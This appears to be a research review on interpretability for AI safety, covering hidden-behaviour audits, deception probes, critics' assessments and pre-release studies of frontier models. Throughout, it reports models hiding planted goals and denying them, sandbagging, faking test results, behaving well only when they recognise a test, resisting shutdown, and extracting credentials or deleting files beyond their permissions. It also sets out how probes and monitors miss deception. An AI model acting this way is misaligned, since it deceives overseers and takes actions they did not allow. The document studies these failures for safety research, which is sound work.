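Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as many times as researchers like. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

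The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 per cent |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0 per cent |
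| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2 per cent |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6 per cent |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate for those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

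In one success for sparse autoencoders, they helped the agent discover that a model was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 when an autoencoder showed it features related to regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

Part of the black-box tools' advantage over white-box tools may come from how the researchers set them up. Without a second AI to write the prompts, the black-box tools were no better than chat. The agent could direct that second AI towards whatever it suspected, whereas the sparse autoencoders were used only on activations from 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen.

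The agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't use it. One model wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

AuditBench gives moderate support to the low-returns claim, at least for auditing with the tools of early 2026. It is harder to apply to the reliability claim because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to identify it. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often an audit would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. But even with ten guesses, the best tool succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, far below 99 per cent.

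White-box tools should have their greatest advantage over black-box ones when a model explains itself misleadingly. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark that varies whether models explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. This is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about how the methods compare on a model that lies. *Pando* also warns that a white-box tool can seem useful only because it prompts the model better, so a fair test must compare it with a black-box method given the same budget.

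### Probes for deception

A monitor that runs while people use a model has to use much less compute than an audit. Linear probes use little enough, and deception is an obvious thing to train them to detect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the probes still worked when the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text. The probes were about equally good at the harder task of distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones.

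The Apollo researchers reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute could replicate this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over all its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they set it from the scores of whole responses instead, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

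A probe that catches 73 per cent of deceptive responses is still useful, but its alarms would need to be checked some other way. If a model wrote 100,000 responses and 100 were deceptive, the probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. A company could have another AI model examine every flagged response, which would still be far cheaper than examining all 100,000.

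A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when its threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded Gemini models carrying out tasks with tools, then ran the recordings through another model and applied a probe to its activations. The probe detected falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the recordings that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. AUROC can hide this weakness because it summarises performance across every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be practical.

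In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), sparse autoencoder features with labels about deception also failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, although features revealed some useful patterns in insider-trading tests. The automatically written labels may have been wrong, or the deception may have depended on many features at once.

### Why there are so few examples of real deception

A probe's detection rate means little unless the test examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most, in which an AI systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

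When a model gives misleading answers, it is often unclear whether it intends to deceive or has only learned a reflex. An opossum can play dead without thinking about what a predator believes, but a poker player who bluffs has to think about what the other players believe. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model may have learned only to respond to the name, without any intention of misleading Alice, and a probe that detects this reflex might not detect a plan to deceive.

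Role-play is another problem, because researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional situation. In one test, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts from this collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to deceive the reader, so it isn't obvious that a deception probe should respond to these lies.

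A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it insisted that it was, and they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. In the role-playing tests, Gemini nearly always dropped the character when they told it to stop. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, then its false claim isn't a lie.

These problems are worse for models than for animals. People can often work out what a dog believes from what it does, because they have a good idea of what it wants. With a model, researchers are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals. In an ordinary conversation it also only talks, so they can't catch it acting against what it says.

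Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this, none of which they think is enough:

- Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, which is a broader category than deception. They would still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could use the model's written reasoning to label the examples. But then every example labelled deceptive would include words about deceiving, and a probe might learn to detect only those words. More advanced models may not write such thoughts down.
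- They could study deception that arises in ordinary use. It is more realistic, but there are also more possible explanations for each case.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones. This might be true, but nobody can confirm it without strategic examples.

Even simple examples of sandbagging can be hard to collect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to collect them from four models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. An example counted only if the model answered a question correctly when honest and incorrectly when sandbagging. Up to 2,000 questions per model produced one usable example from each of the two smaller models and none from the two larger ones.

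Even with good labels, a detector might fail, because different kinds of deception may have nothing in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes the same type of attack. Opponents can see the pattern, but the program may find each move through a separate search, with no internal component that represents that type of attack.

### Models that do seem to know they are lying

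Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. One type of model believes that the user is a woman, uses this belief when it is relevant, and denies having it when asked. The model states the belief in its written reasoning. To check that this was more than a habit of writing certain sentences, the researchers also used indirect tests, such as asking the models to translate sentences into languages where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on the belief in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model, a clear improvement on earlier models of this kind.

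They then compared four lie detectors, including Apollo's probe and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it did not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
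| New "did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another AI reading the written reasoning | – | 0.82 |

A score of 0.52 means that if Apollo's probe flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, it would have caught only about 5 per cent of the lies. Its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold that worked for prompted lies was nearly useless for trained ones.

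The best detector was black-box, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed its belief. A model that concealed its reasoning would be harder for this detector to catch, but perhaps not for a probe, which is the usual argument for using probes.

The probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, without any training, Apollo's probe again did no better than guessing. It seems to be bad at detecting this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The new probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so training probably changed something that probe relied on.

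Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is some evidence against Nanda's worry about scaling, but it covers only models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but that current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about what a model believes. This strongly supports the reliability claim as a description of current methods, but is weaker support for it as a prediction.

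### What planted goals can and cannot show

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they know the right answer, so they can compare tools fairly and see how each one fails. But these tests can't show how often the same tools would find a goal that arose unintentionally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to compare interpretability tools, also says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to naturally occurring behaviour.

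Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A goal that developed over all of training could be more spread out. Auditors in an auditing game also know that there is something to find.

In other ways, models trained to hide a behaviour may be harder to detect than natural schemers. A trained model may have learned a reflex, so that it holds no contrary belief for a probe to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues' models often confessed before further training, which they take as a sign that the models knew about their hidden behaviours. But Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the model underlying AuditBench, wrongly confessed to four of the same behaviours on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. A confession from a Llama model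 is therefore weak evidence that it knows anything about itself. A natural schemer might have to keep its goal in mind across many conversations to carry out a complicated plan, which would give a detector more chances to find it.

Even the training method makes a large difference. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a goal of its own, so neither figure can be used as the catch rate in a calculation like the one with 1,000 models.

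Any test of lie detection also has a circularity problem. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something else, which Cooney and colleagues point out is already a form of lie detection. The confirmed lies in a test are therefore limited to those that some existing method can reveal, so detectors may look better than they are. Cooney and colleagues suggest training models against the detectors to produce harder cases, but researchers would still need some other way to confirm that those models were lying.

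## Critics' reviews of the field's record

The experiments so far each test one tool or one explanation. Several critics have instead reviewed years of published research and asked what it achieved. Such a review can reveal patterns that single experiments miss, such as researchers repeatedly announcing results that later turn out to be wrong. But the conclusion depends on which cases the reviewer includes and how they define success. Ten failures are much less discouraging if researchers tried two hundred methods than if they tried twelve.

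### Casper's demand for useful tools

Stephen Casper's 2023 series of posts is the most explicit about its standard. He treats interpretability as one of many ways to find and fix faults in a model. In an early post, he tells a parable about two researchers trying to fix a classifier with racial biases. The moral is that nobody should get extra credit for using a harder or more interesting method. He would accept any of three results as evidence that a tool is useful:

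- It helps people predict how a model will handle new inputs.
- It lets them control what the model does by editing it.
- It lets them replace a model that does a nontrivial task with a simpler program they have reverse-engineered.

Casper then applies this standard to circuit research in AI safety, most of it inspired by early work on vision networks. He says every paper he names has at least one of four faults: cherry-picked results, toy problems, too much reliance on human labour, and a lack of useful applications.

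Casper's first example of cherry-picking is a 2017 paper on feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The images on the paper's cover are easy to describe, but Casper found random ones from a public collection much less clear. He also cites an experiment in which people predicted neurons' responses better from ordinary images than from generated ones. A commenter objected that generated images can reveal which aspect of an ordinary image a neuron responds to, and Casper agreed that they add something.

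Circuits can also seem meaningful by chance. If researchers look at 1,000 groups of neurons, and 1 per cent happen to resemble a sensible mechanism, they will have ten chance results they could publish. Casper also points to work in which researchers got a network to perform a task just by deleting the weights that didn't help. So finding a part of a network that can do a task doesn't prove that the whole network does the task that way.

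These are good objections to claims about how often a method works. They are weaker against the claim that a particular mechanism exists, which one well-tested example is enough to establish. Casper accepts this and says that the studies of modular addition and of curve detectors in a vision network leave little room for doubt. Some later papers, including Anthropic's on attribution graphs, report more openly how often their methods failed. That makes the successes easier to interpret, though the published examples are still selected.

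Casper objects to testing interpretability tools on toy problems. He argues that nobody needs a neural network for a task that a simple program can do, and that dangerous failures in advanced systems won't come from such simple mechanisms. He wanted benchmarks with planted faults instead. Filan (2023), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, describes one that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans in neural networks. A Trojan is a hidden response to a trigger, such as an image classifier trained to label any picture containing a certain sticker as a fish. Whoever planted the Trojan knows the trigger, so researchers can compare how well different tools find it.

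Casper thinks finding a Trojan is technically very similar to finding a deceptive model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Both involve bad behaviour that rarely appears in testing. But a Trojan can be an automatic response that involves no planning.

He also challenged researchers to work out the rules he had used to label the training data for two small networks. He admits that this was still a toy problem, but it had the advantage that the researchers trying to solve it hadn't picked it themselves.

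### Whether other methods can do the job more cheaply

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's main objection, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, is that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. He goes through 20 benefits that Nanda had proposed and suggests a more direct route to many of them:

- **Predicting sudden gains in ability.** Researchers found that induction heads form at about the time a model learns to copy text. But ordinary tests of copying had already revealed the jump.
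- **Finding weaknesses.** People discovered how to get around GPT models' safeguards without looking inside them.
- **Setting rules for developers.** Regulators can already require tests of dangerous capabilities.
- **Detecting deception.** If a company announced that it had found deception in a model, Segerie would expect it to have relied mainly on prompting. He would rather monitor a model's written reasoning than its activations.

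AuditBench supports Segerie, since its best tools were black-box. But the first two examples concern things that show up in behaviour, and the case for interpretability is strongest where behaviour is misleading. Segerie cites Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and says the field had reached the second level. A commenter who is evidently Hubinger replied that Segerie had left out half of his view. He thinks the alternatives are even harder, because a model can deceive without writing the deception down in any readable form. A method that takes less effort is better only if it succeeds, and nobody has shown that any method reliably catches strategic deception.

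Segerie also criticizes the plan to list a model's features and check each for danger. A feature for guns might belong to a model that plans attacks or to one that screens luggage. A model's awareness of its situation may consist of harmless features, such as those for the date and what its users need, and removing them would make the model less useful. He compares the plan to judging a substance by its individual atoms. The objection seems right about a list of features. An account of how the features interact could avoid it, but would be much longer and harder to produce.

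His remaining worry is that interpretability draws people away from other safety work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability. An organiser replied that the projects were mainly for learning engineering skills, and that he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. His reply bears on the low-returns claim because some interpretability researchers might leave safety research if they lost their funding. If a funder stopped paying ten of them, and six moved to other safety work while four left the field, the six would each have to be about two-thirds more productive than before to make up for the loss.

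Later research has contradicted one of Segerie's claims. He wrote that studying the inside of AlphaZero had taught chess players nothing new, and he doubted that people could gain radically new knowledge from a network's weights or activations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers have since extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters can learn, though this isn't a safety benefit. In a later review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie said that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which Hendrycks and Hiscott list as the field's latest disappointment.

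### Methods that did not last

Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in AI Frontiers reviews roughly a decade of research through five examples. Three are the BERT neurons whose labels changed with the text, the partial explanation of Chinchilla, and the sparse autoencoders that performed worse than a simple baseline. The other two are feature visualisation and saliency maps, both of which began with image classifiers. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that none of the field's findings have "stood the test of time" and that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

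A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. A simple version measures how much the score for "dog" changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. If a tiny classifier's score were 4 times the first pixel plus 0.5 times the second, its map would be (4, 0.5). The maps often look convincing, with the dog lit up and the background dark.

Researchers tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned:

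1. They made a map for a trained network.
2. They replaced the weights in some of its layers with random numbers, destroying what those layers had learned.
3. They made a new map for the same image in the same way.
4. They compared the two.

If the tiny classifier's weights changed to −1 and 3, its map would change to (−1, 3). With some techniques, including guided backpropagation, the maps for real networks hardly changed when the weights did, so they couldn't be explaining what the trained network had learned. Given a photo of a dog, a program that only traced outlines would also produce a picture of the dog, and people would probably find it convincing because they look at the dog too.

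This randomisation test is good because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the map. It can only rule techniques out, since a map that changes might still be wrong. The result also doesn't discredit techniques that calculate their maps in another way, so it is less general than the essay's short account suggests.

### What belongs on the list

Saliency maps are poor evidence about mechanistic interpretability because they show which parts of an input matter, not how a network's internal parts use them. Feature visualisation is more relevant, because it is meant to show what single neurons respond to and circuit researchers have relied on it. The BERT study was itself a warning about how researchers label neurons. Only the work on Chinchilla and on sparse autoencoders clearly belongs on a list of disappointing mechanistic projects, and the baseline that beat the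 autoencoders was also a white-box method.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's list also leaves out successes, such as the explanation of the modular addition network, which has held up for years. They could correctly reply that this explanation doesn't help anyone make a frontier model safe, but that objection is about whether findings are useful rather than whether they last.

The critics are gentler on representation engineering, the method they prefer. They say they have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge, but they list no failures and no comparisons with simpler methods. Many of its techniques use steering vectors, and prompting beat every steering-vector method on *AxBench*. If losing to a simple baseline counts against sparse autoencoders, it should also count against these techniques.

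The essay is still right that researchers repeatedly announce promising methods, only for stricter tests to show that the methods explain less than they thought. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the history of feature dictionaries similarly. A feature labelled "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the label. According to the blog, researchers then gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything and started again. This is a reason to distrust new announcements, but not necessarily to close the field.

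### Improvements that Potts credits to interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts responds to the criticism that interpretability has not led to improvements in AI. He says one could make a very long list of cases where it has. Some of his examples involve state-space models, an alternative to transformers that keeps a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every word.

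| Improvement | What interpretability contributed | How strong the example looks |
|---|---|---|
| A leading image classifier, 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what drove a network's responses, then used it to find a better design | Fairly strong, because the same people built the tool and used it, but the work is old and not about circuits |
| Better state-space models | The discovery of induction heads pointed to an ability that earlier versions lacked | The best mechanistic example, though ordinary tests of copying might have pointed the same way |
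| Better vision transformers | Researchers discovered the value of register tokens, extra slots where the model can store information | Fairly strong, but it didn't require anything like full reverse engineering |
| Better steering of language models | Research on causal abstraction suggested where and how to intervene | Weak, because steering is itself a white-box method and prompting often works better |
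| Longer inputs for language models | Researchers studied how transformers represent the positions of words | Weak, because Potts himself calls this interpretability only "in a broad sense" |

Potts also counts informal studies of how attention behaves as interpretability, including ones that relied on intuition and trial and error. Under a definition that wide, it would be very hard to argue that interpretability has been useless. But Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt the value of explaining models through neurons and circuits, and many of these studies did not attempt that.

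These examples all concern what models can do or how people control them. Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no study of the model's circuits played a part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success to cite, and developers' audits of released models are the obvious place to look for one.

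He also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing for now and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. That comes close to accepting the low-returns claim for the present. He disagrees with the skeptics mostly about the future, where the record is less informative.

### Who gets the credit

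Segerie agrees with Potts that induction heads led to better model designs, but he lists this as a harm because he thinks more capable AI is dangerous. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues say induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a state-space model, and count this as a success.

Critics often can't be sure what interpretability research led to. Orgad and colleagues propose crediting it with decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This is the right test, but applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the research. Redwood Research's attempt to build a highly reliable classifier for descriptions of injury shows the difficulty. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reports that the share of injuries the classifier missed on ordinary test examples fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. People deliberately trying to fool it needed 26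 minutes per success, up from 13.

The most useful technique was a tool that helped people rewrite sentences to fool the classifier, partly by highlighting the words that affected it most. The highlighting was a simple form of interpretability, but the people's own work and training the classifier on the examples they found also contributed. To measure how much the highlighting helped, Redwood would have had to give some people the same tool without the highlighting.

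Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for ideas, and that most of the citations don't credit the papers with changes to how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. This is probably better evidence for low practical returns than the list of five examples in AI Frontiers, because citations give a broader and less selective view. But citations can miss real influence. Segerie mentions a paper that speeds up language models with a method very similar to the logit lens, an interpretability technique for reading a model's predictions at its intermediate layers. The paper doesn't cite the logit lens, and the method's inventors may have borrowed the idea or thought of it themselves.

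Much of the work was meant as basic science, whose benefits can take decades to appear. A commenter on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* compared demanding practical benefits to asking people for the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Segerie reasonably replied that this argument proves too much, since it would justify almost any research.

Basic science can still show progress through unexpected findings. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal picture of the board, which it used to make its predictions. Another commenter called this sort of match between a network's internal structure and the world the most striking result in interpretability, because current theories of learning didn't predict it. Segerie thinks the result is useful mainly for explaining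 AI to people. Both could be right, since the discovery is real but has so far done little to make any model safer.

### What to expect of a young field

Hendrycks and Hiscott say mechanistic interpretability has had more than a decade to prove itself. Orgad and colleagues call the field early-stage and note that models have existed in their current form for only about five years. The longer period is fair for judging whether researchers have learned to test their claims properly, but the shorter one seems fairer for judging tools that work on large language models.

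Potts points out that people once dismissed neural networks, and that number theory looked irrelevant until modern encryption. Like a list containing only failures, these examples are selective. They leave out fields that looked irrelevant and stayed that way, so they can't show how often patience leads to success.

A better comparison would be with other safety methods of a similar age and cost, but none of the three reviews makes it systematically. Segerie comes closest, by pointing to researchers who found text that reliably broke the safeguards of leading models without explaining anything about how the models work. He suspects that safety researchers would have been far more excited by the same result if it had come from studying circuits. His complaint about double standards is fair, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness, whereas someone who uses interpretability to show that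 a model is safe has to rule out all of them.

The critics also differ in how clearly they set their standards beforehand. Casper published his tests and challenges before much of the work on large language models existed, so later results can count for or against him, and he later made predictions that people could score. His verdict on the older papers is less fair, because many of them weren't trying to build tools. Segerie says he erred toward overstating his claims so that readers could dispute specific points. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say how large a return would have been enough, so it is hard to tell what result would have changed their conclusion.

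Some defenders ask critics to prove too much. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* says that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. That standard is reasonable for critics who call the research useless, but it is much too strict for those who claim only that its returns are low, because interpretability could help in most futures and still help less than other work for the same money.

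Orgad and colleagues want researchers to state which problem a study should eventually help solve, what someone could do with the findings, and whether this works better than prompting or fine-tuning. Even at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not practical enough. If researchers stated these aims before getting their results, a later reviewer could count how many had succeeded instead of relying on selected examples.

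## Use of interpretability on deployed frontier models

In August 2025 Potts could not credit interpretability with any safety success. Since then, Anthropic has studied the internals of several models before releasing them, and Google DeepMind's team has investigated worrying behaviour in Gemini. These cases are closer than benchmarks to what the critics asked for. They are also harder to score than experiments with planted goals, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find, and the companies mostly examine their own models.

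### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was much better at recognising tests than earlier models, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Its perfect score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with real users.

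A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to remove this awareness with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the prompts as something like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The researchers subtracted the activations for the second prompt from those for the first to get a direction for being in a test. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations during the alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

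Sparse autoencoders did not beat this vector, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for concepts. This is probably because the team already knew which concept it wanted, as in the comparisons with linear probes. An autoencoder also learns whatever features best reconstruct the activations on ordinary text, and these may not match the difference between a test and real use. Nanda says ambitious reverse engineering contributed essentially nothing to this result.

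The 8 per cent is good evidence that the 0 per cent was misleading, but it does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The true rate could be higher, because subtracting the vector removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. For example, if the direction for "test" also carried some general caution, removing it would make the model more reckless even with real users. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of the method.

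The results also depend on the choice of vector. Several vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail, one of the behaviours Anthropic was testing for. If researchers kept trying vectors until one produced more blackmail, they could get a high rate whatever the model was like. The DeepMind team therefore warns against choosing vectors by how much misbehaviour they produce.

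The main black-box alternative to steering is to write more realistic tests. The DeepMind team thinks this will get harder as models improve, whereas steering has different weaknesses. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment without Sonnet's weights. Hua and colleagues have studied steering against evaluation awareness in an open-source model, so others can examine the method, but they can't use that model to check Anthropic's figure.

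### A shutdown case solved with prompts

Rajamanoharan traced shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to confusion. The DeepMind team did not examine the model's internals, because white-box methods required substantial resources to apply to a model of that size and simpler methods worked. The researchers stopped investigating once a clearer prompt had made Gemini comply every time.

Anyone with access to the model can repeat this test, so it is much easier to check than the work on Sonnet. The team used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous. Partly because of this experience, it now thinks that both kinds of method can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove an explanation wrong.

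The effect of changing the prompt is good evidence of confusion, because a clearer instruction should make less difference to a model with the goal of staying on. It would be weaker evidence about a model that was trying to look obedient, since such a model might also comply once disobedience could no longer pass as a misunderstanding.

In a companion piece, the Google DeepMind team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security flaw into the code that monitors it, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or made a mistake, because the two call for very different responses. They can investigate that one act without proving anything about the model's behaviour elsewhere. This avoids having to prove that deception is absent, but somebody must notice the suspicious act first.

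### Searching training records for trouble

With Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic used internals to look for problems as well as to investigate known ones. In the model's system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, Anthropic describes the following procedure:

1. List worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and use paired examples to find the sparse autoencoder features that respond to them.
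2. Take samples of the model's activity from the later stages of training, and record how strongly each feature activates at its peak.
3. Flag a transcript if this peak would be in the top 1 per cent of a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was just reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
5. Have people review the most worrying groups.

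Step 4 is necessary because the threshold in step 3 is relative. If a million transcripts resembled the reference set, a single feature would flag about 10,000 of them even if the model had done nothing wrong. The threshold also does not measure how many real problems the features miss.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its files for information about how its answer would be scored. In another, the model found that its tools could not complete a task in a web browser, so it opened another application and ran commands through it. An AI monitor that read only the text could probably have caught both, since the commands were in the transcript.

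The third published example is a better case for using internals. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task meant it had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. Someone reading the transcript might see only a sensible workaround. But a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for doing something it represented as wrong could encourage it to break rules elsewhere. This interpretation depends on the feature being labelled correctly.

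Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this procedure had found, so the features influenced how it trained a real model. It never trained the model directly on the feature activations, which avoids most of the pressure towards unreadable thoughts that Segerie described. Anthropic's examples do not show whether the features revealed more than a text-only monitor with the same budget would have.

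### Features that work in both directions

Anthropic also studied the internals of earlier versions of Mythos Preview to learn why they sometimes acted recklessly to finish a task. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change. The user replied, "But you did it before!", and the model eventually tried to extract credentials from the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points.

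Strengthening this feature made the model search for credentials much less, not more, because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model no longer considered the idea and did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A developer who deleted the feature to make the model safer might therefore also remove a source of caution.

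The results for emotions were similarly hard to guess. Anthropic cut off real sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them many times. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did "cautious" or "perfectionist".

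These experiments changed the model's activations and measured the resulting behavior, so they are stronger evidence than feature labels alone. A person reading transcripts would be unlikely to guess the result. But a black-box experimenter could have discovered the benefit of deliberation by telling the model to think before acting, and that instruction might be a simpler remedy than adjusting the model's emotions.

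Anthropic had less success explaining how training had produced the reckless behaviour. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had become more common during the later stages of training, but the researchers found it hard to link these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages. Ordinary text searches of the training data for telling phrases or commands sometimes worked, and were more useful than the features for this purpose.

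### Turning activations into sentences

A feature label is only a few words long, and a person still has to work out what several active features mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces short passages of text instead. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is accurate.

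The score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the activations)

If the variance is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. The researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best descriptions therefore leave out about a fifth of the variance at the one layer the method reads.

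This reward does not depend on whether the description is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers rely on the initial training on summaries, plus a penalty for drifting too far, to keep the text readable. The descriptions do contain false details. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, might include a king whom the passage never mentions. General themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

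The method's clearest success came during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not.

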